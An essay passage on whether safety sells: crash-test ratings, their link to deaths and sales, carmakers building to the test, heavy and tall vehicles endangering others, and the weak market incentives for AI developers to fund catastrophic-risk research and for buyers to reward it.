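The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has run a frontal crash test since 1995. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) describes the current version. The car hits a barrier faced with crushable aluminium honeycomb at 40 mph, striking it with only 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. The forces are similar to those in a collision between two cars of equal weight, each travelling at just under 40 mph. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and one the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child sits behind it.

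Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs. Engineers put greasepaint on the rear dummy's head so that it marks anything it hits. They check on video whether the lap belt slid off the pelvis onto the abdomen, where it can cause injuries, and they examine how well the cabin kept its shape. IIHS grades each result as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, combines them into an overall grade, and publishes it under the model's name. In 2022 the Toyota RAV4 earned an overall grade of acceptable, with good grades in nine of ten categories and a poor one in the tenth because the rear lap belt had moved.

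The government's New Car Assessment Program is older and simpler. NHTSA runs it at public expense under a 1973 law, and when Kahane wrote, it tested about 30 models a year. A car with belted dummies in both front seats hits a rigid barrier across its full width at 35 mph. The main measurements are the Head Injury Criterion, which sums up the force on the head during the crash, the peak deceleration of the chest, and the load on each thigh bone. US law already limited all of these in a 30 mph crash, but carmakers didn't have to meet the limits at 35 mph, when the car has to absorb about a third more energy. Fewer than a quarter of cars met the limits at 35 mph in 1979, but more than 60% did in 1986 to 1991. Starting with the 1994 models, NHTSA converted the readings into probabilities of injury and published them as stars. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains the system.

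Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, began in 1997 with the backing of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. IIHS depends entirely on insurers. Duong and Scott (2025) record in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* that three insurance associations, which together represented 80% of the US car insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959.

Insurers have a good reason to fund crash tests, since they pay for the injuries. In *Crash Test Dummies*, Pruitt and Hoffer (2004) found that injury claims within a class of vehicle closely followed the crash ratings. But an insurer with 5% of the market would gain little by running tests alone, because about 95% of the savings from safer cars would go to its competitors. Associations that together cover four-fifths of the market capture most of the savings. Competition may later pass those savings on to drivers as lower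 premiums, but until then each insurer profits when claims fall faster than it expected. Crash testing is a public good, and insurers have funded it out of self-interest for decades because they already bore the losses, which were numerous enough every year to be worth reducing.

### Whether good ratings mean fewer deaths

Early attempts to check the government's scores against real deaths mostly failed because the dummies wore belts and most drivers did not until states began to require them in the mid-1980s. By 1993 Kahane had enough fatal head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers had worn belts. Both cars go through nearly the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver was reckless. He found 396 collisions in which NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones, and he calculated how many drivers would be expected to die in each group of cars given the cars' weights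 and the drivers' age and sex.

In 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g in its test and the other had not. In the cars with the worse score 80 drivers died, against 68.2 expected. In the cars with the better score 74 died, against 77.6 expected. The relative risk in the better cars was therefore

*(74 ÷ 77.6) ÷ (80 ÷ 68.2) = 0.81,*

or 19% lower. Other ways of dividing good scores from poor ones mostly gave reductions of 15 to 25%. Kahane found no significant difference between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones, so the test was better at exposing bad cars than at ranking decent ones.

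Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, checked the IIHS ratings in a similar way and found a much larger effect. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of a vehicle rated good than for the driver of one rated poor. The estimate was imprecise, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%. For two-vehicle crashes in general, the reduction was 34% and was not statistically significant.

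The newest IIHS frontal rating has a smaller effect. It covers small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared death rates among drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes, controlling for age, sex, vehicle type, weight and the number of vehicles involved. Across all these crashes, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Small-overlap crashes make up only about a quarter of serious frontal crashes in cars that do well on the older test. If the whole benefit fell within that quarter, the risk there would have dropped by nearly half. This estimate is rough because better structures probably help in other crashes too.

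Virginia Commonwealth University researchers found that both the government's and IIHS's crash ratings matched the safety records of cars on the road, but not those of trucks, according to *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007).

Showing that the ratings caused the improvement is harder. Kahane studied head-on collisions between 1979–82 cars and 1983–91 cars and found that drivers of the newer cars had a 22% lower risk of death. Test scores improved over the same years. But the government was also starting to require protection that worked without any action by the occupant, such as airbags and automatic belts, and Kahane warned that his statistics could not separate the effect of this requirement from that of the ratings. The ratings account for some of the lives saved, but nobody has shown how many.

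### Whether good ratings sell cars

Evidence that ratings affect sales is weaker. Pruitt and Hoffer studied IIHS crash tests that NBC's Dateline broadcast, and found no effect on carmakers' market shares or share prices. They thought the way the programme presented the tests might partly explain this. Buyers also already had a fair idea of which vehicles were safe, so they may have learned little from the broadcasts.

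IIHS's own surveys of car dealers, however, suggest that good ratings can raise sales. In August 2012 IIHS announced that the Volvo S60 had done well in the first round of its small-overlap test, and the news coverage reached an estimated audience of 204 million. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reported that 158 dealers sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, a 41% increase. Sales of all Volvos rose by 18%.

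These increases look less impressive beside the rest of her figures. Volvo's sales were weak in the week before the announcement. The week before that, 156 of the dealers sold 1,046 Volvos, more than in any of the three weeks that followed. They sold 1,766 in the fortnight that included the announcement, down from 1,844 in the fortnight before. The S60's share of those sales, however, rose from about 31% to 40%. The rating probably did increase S60 sales, but some of the buyers might otherwise have chosen another Volvo.

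A second survey, Cicchino (2013), *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, found that sales of the Subaru Forester, which had earned a good rating, rose by 14% from the week before the announcement to the week after. The rating may not explain all of the rise, because sales of all Subarus rose by 11% and the second week included part of a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales. The Jeep Patriot had earned a poor rating, and its sales hardly changed, from 426 to 419. Only 38% of Jeep's dealers had heard about the rating, against 93% of Subaru's, and only 5% of Jeep's dealers recalled a customer having second thoughts because of the tests. On this evidence, a good rating raises sales slightly and a poor one hardly reduces them. Adrian Lund, then IIHS's president, was more confident. "Safety sells," he said in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost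 from good crash test ratings*, contradicting the lesson the industry had drawn from Ford's campaign. The same article cites a 2010 poll in which 86% of drivers called safety very important when buying a car, but the drivers did not have to pay for safety to say so.

Duong and Scott use a better method. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well enough in a set of tests, and changes the required grades from year to year. Two cars with the same grades may therefore differ in whether they hold the award. Duong and Scott compared such cars in Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, which let them separate the effect of the award from the quality of the car. They relate their results to other studies in which buyers respond strongly to prominent signals, even incomplete ones.

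Carmakers have reacted to ratings much more strongly than the sales figures would justify. Within four years of the first small-overlap results, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). A manufacturer may act because it fears losing sales, without waiting to measure the loss, and it has to expect its rivals to use the results. On the day of the 2012 announcement, Volvo's American arm published *Volvo S60 Earns Top Rating of "Good" in IIHS' New Crash Test* (2012), which named six competing models that had scored lower. Public ratings can put pressure on sellers even when few buyers read them, as long as the improvement is affordable and the sellers believe that buyers care.

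### Building to the test

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, but people were still being hurt in good-rated cars. IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) explains that in a 2009 study of these cars, nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front end. Typically the corner of the car had hit a tree, a pole or another vehicle, missing the main beams that absorb the energy. IIHS's small-overlap test recreates this by driving a car at 40 mph so that a quarter of its width hits a rigid, five-foot-high barrier.

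IIHS began with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, the Infiniti G was acceptable, four cars were marginal, and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. Six of the eight cars rated marginal or poor had held the Top Safety Pick award, according to Inquirer's *Volvo S60, Acura TL garner top ratings in severe offset crash test*. Lund explained in Work Truck's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* (2012) that most manufacturers designed their cars to excel in the existing tests. These were expensive cars from companies with excellent engineers, so a lack of money or skill can't have been the main reason for the low ratings.

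Manufacturers then improved the side of the car that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS ran the small-overlap test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue visibly had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still performed worse on the passenger's side, probably because the manufacturers had used stronger or thicker metal only around the driver.

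IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more models quickly. That was sensible, since every car has a driver and many carry nobody else, but more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

IIHS also ran the older, 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, was not surprised. Countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and only on the left. The RAV4 was strong on both sides in the 40% test but only on the left in the small-overlap test, which is strong evidence that manufacturers were building to the test.

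Carmakers had neglected the back seat for longer. In 2022 IIHS added a rear passenger to its original frontal test and tested 15 small SUVs that had all rated good in the old version. Two rated good in the new one, and nine rated poor. In vehicles from the 2007 model year onwards, the risk of a fatal injury for people wearing belts was 46% higher in the back than in the front. The back had once been safer, because the front of the cabin tended to collapse. As cabins grew stronger, manufacturers fitted airbags and better belts in the front, where the test dummies sat, and often left them out of the back.

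A tougher side test had given a similar result a year earlier. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reported that all 20 small SUVs tested had been rated good in the old test, but only one was rated good in the new version.

| New IIHS test | Models | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, driver's side (2012) | 11 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
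| Small overlap, passenger's side (2016) | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tougher side test (2021) | 20 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Frontal test with rear passenger (2022) | 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Only 6 of these 53 results were rated good. IIHS chooses new tests where it suspects a weakness, which partly explains the low pass rate, and half of the vehicles in the 2021 side test were rated at least acceptable. Protection carried over somewhat from tested crashes to untested ones, but not reliably, and sometimes it did not extend to the next seat.

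Manufacturers who build to a good test still save lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of people seriously hurt in frontal crashes of well-rated vehicles. Only 6% had been in a full-width crash like the one in the government's test, and none of them had died. The government's programme had largely solved the problem it measured.

### Volvo's early work on small overlaps

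The Volvo S60's crash-test performance is the strongest evidence that a company with a safety brand will pay for protection that nobody rates. When IIHS surprised carmakers with its small-overlap test in 2012, the S60 had the best structure of the 11 cars tested. Parts of the Lexus IS's cabin were pushed in up to ten times as far as the S60's, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Most luxury cars tested fail new 'overlap frontal crash' tests* (2012).

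Volvo had been working on this kind of crash for more than twenty years. *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap*, by Volvo engineers Jakobsson, McInally and colleagues (2013), describes a test from the early 1990s in which 20 to 40% of the car's front hit a rigid barrier at up to 65 km/h (about 40 mph). The test was very close to the one IIHS later adopted. Volvo angled the car's front beams to follow the wheel housings and linked them to a frame that carried the force up into the roof and back into the doors. The first car with this structure was the 850 of 1991, so the work must have begun some years earlier. IIHS's announcement, which Volvo (2012) reissued as a press release, dates Volvo's small-overlap tests to the late 1980s.

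No outside body in the United States or Europe published ratings for small-overlap crashes before 2012. Until then, Volvo customers could not have compared the part of the car that protects people in these crashes with a rival's, and very few probably knew it existed. Volvo still kept refining it from one model to the next. As with the seat belt, customers left the details to Volvo's engineers. Volvo Cars said in *Volvo S60 earns top result in severe offset crash test* (2012) that it aimed to protect people in most of the crashes that happen in real traffic.

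But a car could do well without a reputation for safety like Volvo's. The Acura TL also earned a good rating, though Acura, Honda's luxury brand, had no comparable reputation. Volvo also didn't lead in every test. Its XC40 was one of the two vehicles rated good in the 2022 rear-seat test, but it was rated only acceptable in the 2021 side test, with a marginal grade for its structure.

Volvo also had reasons to expect a commercial return. It knew from investigating real crashes that small-overlap crashes were hurting its customers, and a customer who survives a bad crash may well buy another Volvo. It patented a later version of the structure in 2001, which made it harder for rivals to copy. When a rating finally arrived, Volvo had a good result to advertise. A safety brand can evidently pay for long-running research that customers never see. In this case the research protected those customers,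 and Volvo's engineers could check from crash reports whether it was working.

### What a working rating needs

A rating means little unless the same car would get nearly the same score twice. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) allows an error of only 1 km/h in the speed and one percentage point in the overlap. The government's early programme was less dependable. *Highway Safety*, a 1995 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the consistency of the results questionable and warned that they might mislead buyers. GAO had compared the scores with carmakers' own crash tests. A National Academies study reported that NHTSA crashed only one car of each model to save money, so nobody knew how much the scores varied by chance, and the published ratings gave no margin of error.

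The testers also needed real crashes to check the scores against. Even on American roads, it took about 14 years from the start of the government's programme before Kahane had enough fatal collisions between belted drivers to show that the scores reflected safety in real crashes. Testers could not check a rating this way for a kind of accident that happens once in a generation or has never happened.

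Neither NHTSA nor IIHS sells cars, and IIHS's funders lose money when people are hurt, so both have good reason to publish bad results. But the testers are not completely separate from the carmakers. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front*, Volvo itself ran the crash test behind the current S60's driver-side small-overlap rating. IIHS still assigns the grade and can run its own test if it doubts the result.

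Finally, testers have to change a test once manufacturers have mastered it. IIHS now rates both sides of the car in small-overlap crashes and publishes the lower grade, so strengthening only the driver's side no longer earns a good rating. In 2021 it replaced the 3,300-pound barrier in its side test with one of 4,200 pounds, closer to the weight of a modern SUV, and raised the speed from 31 to 37 mph. It tightened the rear-seat criteria in 2024, only two years after introducing them, and the unchanged RAV4 dropped from acceptable to marginal. Such revisions can still come very late, as Volvo was staging small-overlap crashes more than twenty years before IIHS began to rate them. Joe Nolan, who ran vehicle research at IIHS, has said that all its tests "start with real-world crash data", which means IIHS learned what to test next only after people had died or been seriously injured in cars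 with good ratings.

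## Harm to people outside the sale

IIHS's frontal and side crash tests measure how well a car protects its own occupants. They don't measure the harm it does to pedestrians or people in the vehicle it hits, although every buyer imposes some risk on both. Road safety is therefore a good test of whether customers who pay for their own protection will also pay to protect others.

### Heavier vehicles

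When a heavy vehicle hits a light one, the people in the heavy one usually fare better. Partly for this reason, many American families have replaced their cars with sport utility vehicles (SUVs), vans and pickup trucks. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White 2004) estimated that each million light trucks that replace cars cause 34 to 93 more deaths a year among car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For every fatal crash that the people in large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 more fatal crashes happened to others. The added risk is one death for every 11,000 to 29,000 years of driving a light truck, so no owner could learn of it from experience.

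White (2002), in an earlier draft of the paper, illustrated the problem with an invented town that has 1,000 vehicles and 10 two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $25 if one is heavy, and $10 if both are. Crashes cost the town $150 a year when every vehicle is light and $190 when 40% of owners have switched to heavy vehicles. The total falls back to $150 only when 80% have switched. In a real town it might never fall that far, because some crashes involve pedestrians and cyclists, who remain light.

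White examined why the law mostly doesn't make drivers of heavy vehicles pay for the extra harm they cause. Under negligence rules, courts ask whether a driver was careless, and they hold the driver of a heavy pickup to the same standard as the driver of a small car, so a careful driver owes nothing for the damage that the extra weight does. In states with no-fault rules, people in light vehicles bear their own losses when a heavy one hits them. Traffic fines don't depend on the type of vehicle either. Because the law so often doesn't hold owners of heavy vehicles liable, insurers can do little or nothing to correct this by charging them more.

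Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds that Kill*, used more than ten million police accident reports from eight states, covering 1989 to 2008, and determined each vehicle's weight from its identification number. They found that a striking vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 40 to 50%. Single-car accidents showed no sign that aggressive drivers prefer heavy vehicles, a preference that would exaggerate the effect of weight. The results were also similar when they used weight differences unrelated to the choice of model, such as those due to the number of passengers. They estimated the total cost to others at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle, compared with a fleet of very small cars.

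The two studies disagree about how this harm compares with the owner's gain. Anderson and Auffhammer call extra weight a "zero sum game", in which the heavy vehicle's occupants gain about as much safety as others lose. White's published ratio of harm to gain is much higher, perhaps because trucks differ from cars in height and stiffness as well as weight, and because she counted pedestrians. Her draft had put the ratio at 2.6 for light trucks and only 0.44 for SUVs, though the SUV figure came from a sample with just 16 fatal crashes. The exact ratio is clearly uncertain, but the harm to others is large in all these estimates. Demand for safety did nothing to prevent that harm, and some of that demand caused it.

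### Bonnet height and pedestrians

The height and shape of a vehicle's front matter much more to a pedestrian than its weight, since even a small car is many times heavier than a person. A low, sloping bonnet tends to hit the legs and roll the person up onto the car. A tall front hits the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward onto the road, where the vehicle may run them over.

Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, studied 17,897 police-reported crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian in seven states, and measured the vehicles' fronts from photographs. Pedestrians hit by tall fronts, whether blunt or sloped, were about 45% more likely to die than those hit by low, sloping ones. Those hit by blunt fronts of medium height were 26% more likely to die. "Tall" meant more than 40 inches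 and "low" meant 30 inches or less, according to Claims Journal (2023).

A smaller IIHS study, *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), also accounted for speed. It analysed 202 crashes for which investigators had estimated the vehicle's speed. Severe crashes were overrepresented, so the study gave them less weight to match the national pattern. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), at 27 mph, the sample's average speed, a median-height car had a 30% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, compared with 62% for a median-height pickup, whose front was 13 inches higher. The estimated risk of death rose from 2.7% to 12%, but with so few crashes this difference was not statistically significant.

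American buyers have shown little sign of avoiding vehicle shapes that are more dangerous to pedestrians. Monfort and Mueller note that SUVs grew from 30% of registered passenger vehicles in 2010 to 57% in 2023. Pedestrian deaths have risen by 78% since 2009, according to *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (2026), but the shift to SUVs does not explain most of that rise. Even if every SUV were 45% more likely than other vehicles to kill the people it hit, and the number of crashes had stayed the same, the shift would have raised deaths by only about 11%.

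### How carmakers came to protect pedestrians

Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since it began in 1997, by firing dummy heads and legs at the fronts of cars. At first it published the result separately from the star rating for occupant protection, so buyers could easily ignore it. In 2009 it made the pedestrian score part of the overall rating and set a minimum pedestrian score for five stars. A directive the European Union adopted in 2003 had already required new models to pass basic pedestrian tests from 2005, regardless of buyer demand.

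In November 2024, decades after Europe, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* added a pedestrian test to the US government's ratings. The test uses most of Euro NCAP's methods and simulates a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 25 mph. But NHTSA had proposed to begin by only identifying the models that met a minimum standard, not rating how well each one did, which would give a carmaker that expected to pass little reason to do better.

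NHTSA planned to start the test with 2026 models. Shepardson (2025) reported that a group representing nearly all the major carmakers complained in April 2025 that the agency had not published its test procedures, and in September NHTSA postponed the test to the 2027 model year. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, confirms that the 2024 decision didn't include the procedures.

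The test may also miss much of what makes American vehicles dangerous. IIHS (2023) told NHTSA that the proposed tests did not assess how tall fronts throw people to the ground. SUVs and pickups also injure the torso more often than ordinary cars do. Olsson and Jermakian (2026) studied this problem in *Effect of medium and tall hood leading edge vehicle front-end characteristics*, using computer models of vehicles and human bodies. Carmakers that designed for the European test could score well on head and leg protection without changing the height of the front.

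Buyers probably contributed less to pedestrian protection than scoring or law did. When Americans could choose without a pedestrian rating or a legal minimum, they chose taller vehicles. Euro NCAP's 2009 rating worked through buyers' concern for their own safety. It combined occupant protection, which customers wanted, with pedestrian protection, which they mostly ignored, so a carmaker that wanted five stars to attract safety-conscious drivers had to protect pedestrians too. The directive also covered carmakers that didn't care about stars, but a legal minimum gives carmakers no reason to exceed it.

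The number of lives the scoring and the law saved is harder to estimate. Monfort and Mueller compared their results with a study of German crashes, 87% of which involved ordinary cars. Americans hit by a car of median height faced about the same risk as the German pedestrians, while those hit by a pickup faced a much higher one. If European pedestrian rules had made a very large difference, the Germans should have fared better than Americans hit by ordinary cars. The comparison is crude, because the German crashes go back to 1999, before the rules took effect, and manufacturers sell many of the same designs on both continents. But it suggests that Europe's pedestrians are safer largely because Europeans drive lower vehicles.

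Fuel taxes may be part of the reason. Anderson and Auffhammer favour a higher petrol tax in the United States as a simple way to charge drivers for the harm done by vehicle weight, and they think European taxes may be much closer to the right level. Fuel taxes, which have nothing to do with crash tests, may therefore have protected other road users as much as any safety rating did.

### Volvo's pedestrian airbag

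In 2012 Volvo introduced the first pedestrian airbag, on its V40 hatchback. Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Corporation's pedestrian airbag* (2012) explains that the worst head injuries come from the hard structure under the bonnet, the lower edge of the windscreen and the pillars beside it. Seven sensors at the front of the car detected a collision with a person's leg, and the airbag inflated around the base of the windscreen. It worked at speeds of 12 to 31 mph and could cut pedestrian deaths by 5%, according to What Car?'s *Volvo's pedestrian airbag explained*.

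Volvo's pedestrian airbag supports the idea that a safety brand can protect people other than its customers, since a carmaker interested only in its customers would have had little reason to develop it. Volvo fitted the airbag as standard, so buyers paid for it whether or not they cared about pedestrians, much as they had paid for seat belts that most of them left unfastened.

But by then Volvo also had reason to expect a reward. What Car? reported that the V40 had just earned the best result in Euro NCAP's history, partly because of the airbag. Before 2009, the airbag could not have improved a car's overall rating. Volvo also linked the airbag to its own customers' safety when promoting it. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's Safety World First Set To Help Further Reduce the 1.3 Million* (2012) called it the next step towards a target that nobody should be killed or injured in a new Volvo by 2020, which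 did not cover pedestrians killed by a Volvo.

Volvo did not plan to sell the V40 in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *Volvo Debuts Pedestrian Airbag in V40* (2012), and it discontinued the model in 2019. Unlike the three-point belt, the airbag appears not to have spread to the rest of the company's range. There may have been good engineering reasons for this, since automatic brakes that detect pedestrians can prevent a collision altogether. Still, Volvo worked on small-overlap crashes for more than twenty years to protect its own customers, with no rating to reward it, whereas it introduced the pedestrian airbag when a rating rewarded it and seems to have used it in only one model.

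### What customers would gain from preventing a catastrophe

Pedestrians are at least easy to count, and a carmaker can estimate how many of them a new feature would save. Catastrophic-risk research offers much smaller reductions in the chance of much larger disasters. Suppose that a research programme costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill one million people by 1 in 10,000. It then saves

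*1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 expected lives,*

which are worth $1 billion if each is worth $10 million. The programme just pays for itself. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the benefit is 12.5 cents each. If the developer has 1.2 billion users, together they hold $150 million of it, or 15%. To cover the cost, each of them would have to pay about 83 cents, more than six times what the programme is worth to them. The other 85% of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer.

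Changing the size of the disaster shows that the main problem is not that AI has too few users. The table adds a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a developer worth $1 trillion that would lose its entire value in either case.

| Value of reducing the chance by 1 in 10,000 | One million die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 100 | 800,000 |
| To the whole world | $1 billion | $8 trillion |
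| To each person | 12.5 cents | $1,000 |
| To 1.2 billion users together | $150 million | $1.2 trillion |
| To the developer | $100 million | $100 million |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme is worth, to users alone, 1,200 times its cost. But no user has a selfish reason to pay for it, since each gets the same protection while using a cheaper rival or no AI at all. This free-rider problem is why people pay for armies through taxes. A heavier car doesn't have this problem, because it protects only the people riding in it.

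The developer also can't promise that its research will prevent the disaster, because a rival's model might cause it. Suppose four developers are equally likely to cause the catastrophe, and the programme achieves its full effect only if all four use the results. If just one does, the benefit to its users falls from $150 million to $37.5 million. The benefit may fall further if the danger is deliberate misuse, since an attacker refused by the careful developer's model can try the other three. Publishing the research would let every developer use it, but the one that paid for it would then have higher costs than its rivals without having a safer product.

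These sums are small for each customer, which also helps the developer. A company with loyal customers and healthy profits could fund the programme, if its leaders wanted to, by charging each customer 83 cents more a year, and hardly anyone would leave. But customers would not be rewarding the research, and a rival that skipped it would keep the money.

### Markets, liability and regulation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI, places these problems in a wider account of why companies make safe products. It identifies three main incentives, which come from customers, liability law and regulation, and argues that each appears weaker in AI than in other industries.

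Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product only if they know it is unsafe. If a model's first failure might be irreversible, waiting for it to fail is a poor way to find out. Overconfident developers will spend too little even on the safety their customers want. Many of the people a model could harm are not customers. The paper gives the example of software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A biased prediction harms the defendant, but someone else bought the software.

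Liability law can make a company pay for harm to strangers. But some harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, have too many causes to pin on one company, and future generations can't sue anyone. A company also can't pay more than it has, so it may give the worst outcomes too little weight. In the invented example, one million deaths would cost $10 trillion, but a court could take only $1 trillion from the developer. Reducing the chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000 is therefore worth only $100 million to the developer, a tenth of what the programme costs. Liability law also fails to charge White's drivers for the danger of a heavy vehicle, even though a car crash usually involves a known driver, a known victim and compulsory insurance.

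Regulation can require protection that nobody wants to buy, as the European directive did for pedestrians. Askell and colleagues expected regulating AI to be difficult because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, companies could move to another country, and rules might arrive too late. They wrote when governments had made few rules specifically for AI, so this was partly a forecast.

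Competition can weaken all these incentives. Suppose that the first company to release a new kind of system gains a large advantage. If one developer cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs too. If they all do so, each is about as likely to be first as before, but the systems are more dangerous. Even if the companies would all prefer the safer outcome, they may be unable to reach it by acting alone.

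This argument depends on the advantage of being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be small because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't cut safety in the same way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers together make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. That answer is a much weaker endorsement of markets than the claim that customers will reward safe AI, because it also relies on regulation and liability.

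### Altruists, large customers and the developer's own survival

The strongest reply to the free-rider argument is that customers may care about other people. Its force depends heavily on how good the research is. In the case with one million deaths, each dollar spent buys one dollar's worth of protection, nearly all of it for strangers, so customers would have to care about strangers as much as about themselves to think the dollar well spent. If everyone would die, each dollar buys $8,000 worth of protection, so customers who cared about a stranger one eight-thousandth as much as about themselves would have reason to pay. Modestly altruistic customers could fund a great deal of research if the stakes were that high and they believed it.

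Subscribers would have to take a lot on trust, however, because nobody can verify a figure like 1 in 10,000, and they can't see whether the extra dollar went to catastrophic-risk research or to advertising. A donor who gave directly to an independent research group would at least know what the money was meant for. Car buying is not an encouraging precedent either. Researchers have measured the risk that tall vehicles pose to their buyers' neighbours, and people still buy them, though many buyers may never have heard of the research.

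Large firms have more at stake than individuals. Suppose the catastrophe would also cost the world economy $10 trillion, and one company would bear 1% of this, or $100 billion. Few companies could lose that much. The programme would be worth $10 million to that company, so raising $1 billion would take a hundred such companies, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Governments are even larger customers. The United States has about 340 million people, and their share of the original benefit would be about $42 million.

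Large customers could pool their money to prevent an AI catastrophe, as the insurers behind IIHS did to pay for crash tests. But insurers see thousands of injury claims every year and can watch them fall as cars improve. The customers would have no such evidence that their spending was working, so they would find it harder to justify to their owners.

A catastrophe might also destroy the developer, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent one. Askell and colleagues note that a company won't treat a disaster as someone else's problem if it harms the company or its customers, though it may still give the disaster too little weight. This is because the developer can lose only what it is worth. In the table, the programme is therefore worth the same $100 million to the developer whether one million people die or everyone does. The developer bears 10% of the total loss if one million people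 die, but only about 1 part in 80,000 if everyone does, so its financial incentive covers a smaller share of the harm as the disaster gets worse. If everyone died, its owners and staff would die too, and their wish to survive is probably a stronger motive than the share price. Shareholders who also own much of the rest of the economy would lose more than their stake in the developer.

Even a developer that badly wants to survive gains little by being careful alone if a reckless rival could cause the same disaster, and much more if its rivals are careful too. Askell and colleagues list high shared losses among the conditions that help competing companies cooperate, along with trust and limited gains from cheating. Fear of a common disaster is therefore a better reason for developers to agree on safety standards than for any one of them to expect customers to pay for its restraint.

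## What buyers of AI reward

AI developers have had only a few years to learn whether safety sells, while carmakers have had decades. So far, AI customers' choices between suppliers, and especially their reactions when some suppliers failed publicly, are better evidence than their answers to polls.

### What buyers say

Americans are using AI more even though they tell pollsters that it worries them. In Gioino's summary of polls from 2026, Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and that only a small minority expect it to do more good than harm over the next twenty years. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains.

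They may want safer AI and see no product that offers it, or they may dislike the technology in general but use it because it helps them. Polls like these can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could test this better by offering people two equally capable chatbots at different prices, one of which makes fewer mistakes or is harder to misuse.

Businesses give more specific reasons. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Fortune in 2025 that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Fortune added that independent safety benchmarks supported this view. This is good evidence for the market claim, because the customers seem to have been right about which model was safer and a large supplier acted on their view.

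It is less clear whether these buyers wanted anything beyond protection of their own business. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's former head of sales, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, meaning that it rarely hallucinates and does what they ask. By that definition, a safe model is hard to distinguish from a good one. She also called this reliability "table stakes", the least a supplier must offer to be considered. If she is right, a bank might reject every model it thinks insecure and then choose among the rest on ability and price, so developers would earn nothing by exceeding the bank's minimum.

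Market-share surveys show which developers lead, but not why buyers choose them. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third in 2025, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures, citing its more than one million business customers. Figures the two developers gave their investors that summer showed a narrower lead for Anthropic, with $3.1 billion in revenue from its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, against $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

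### Accuracy, ability and price

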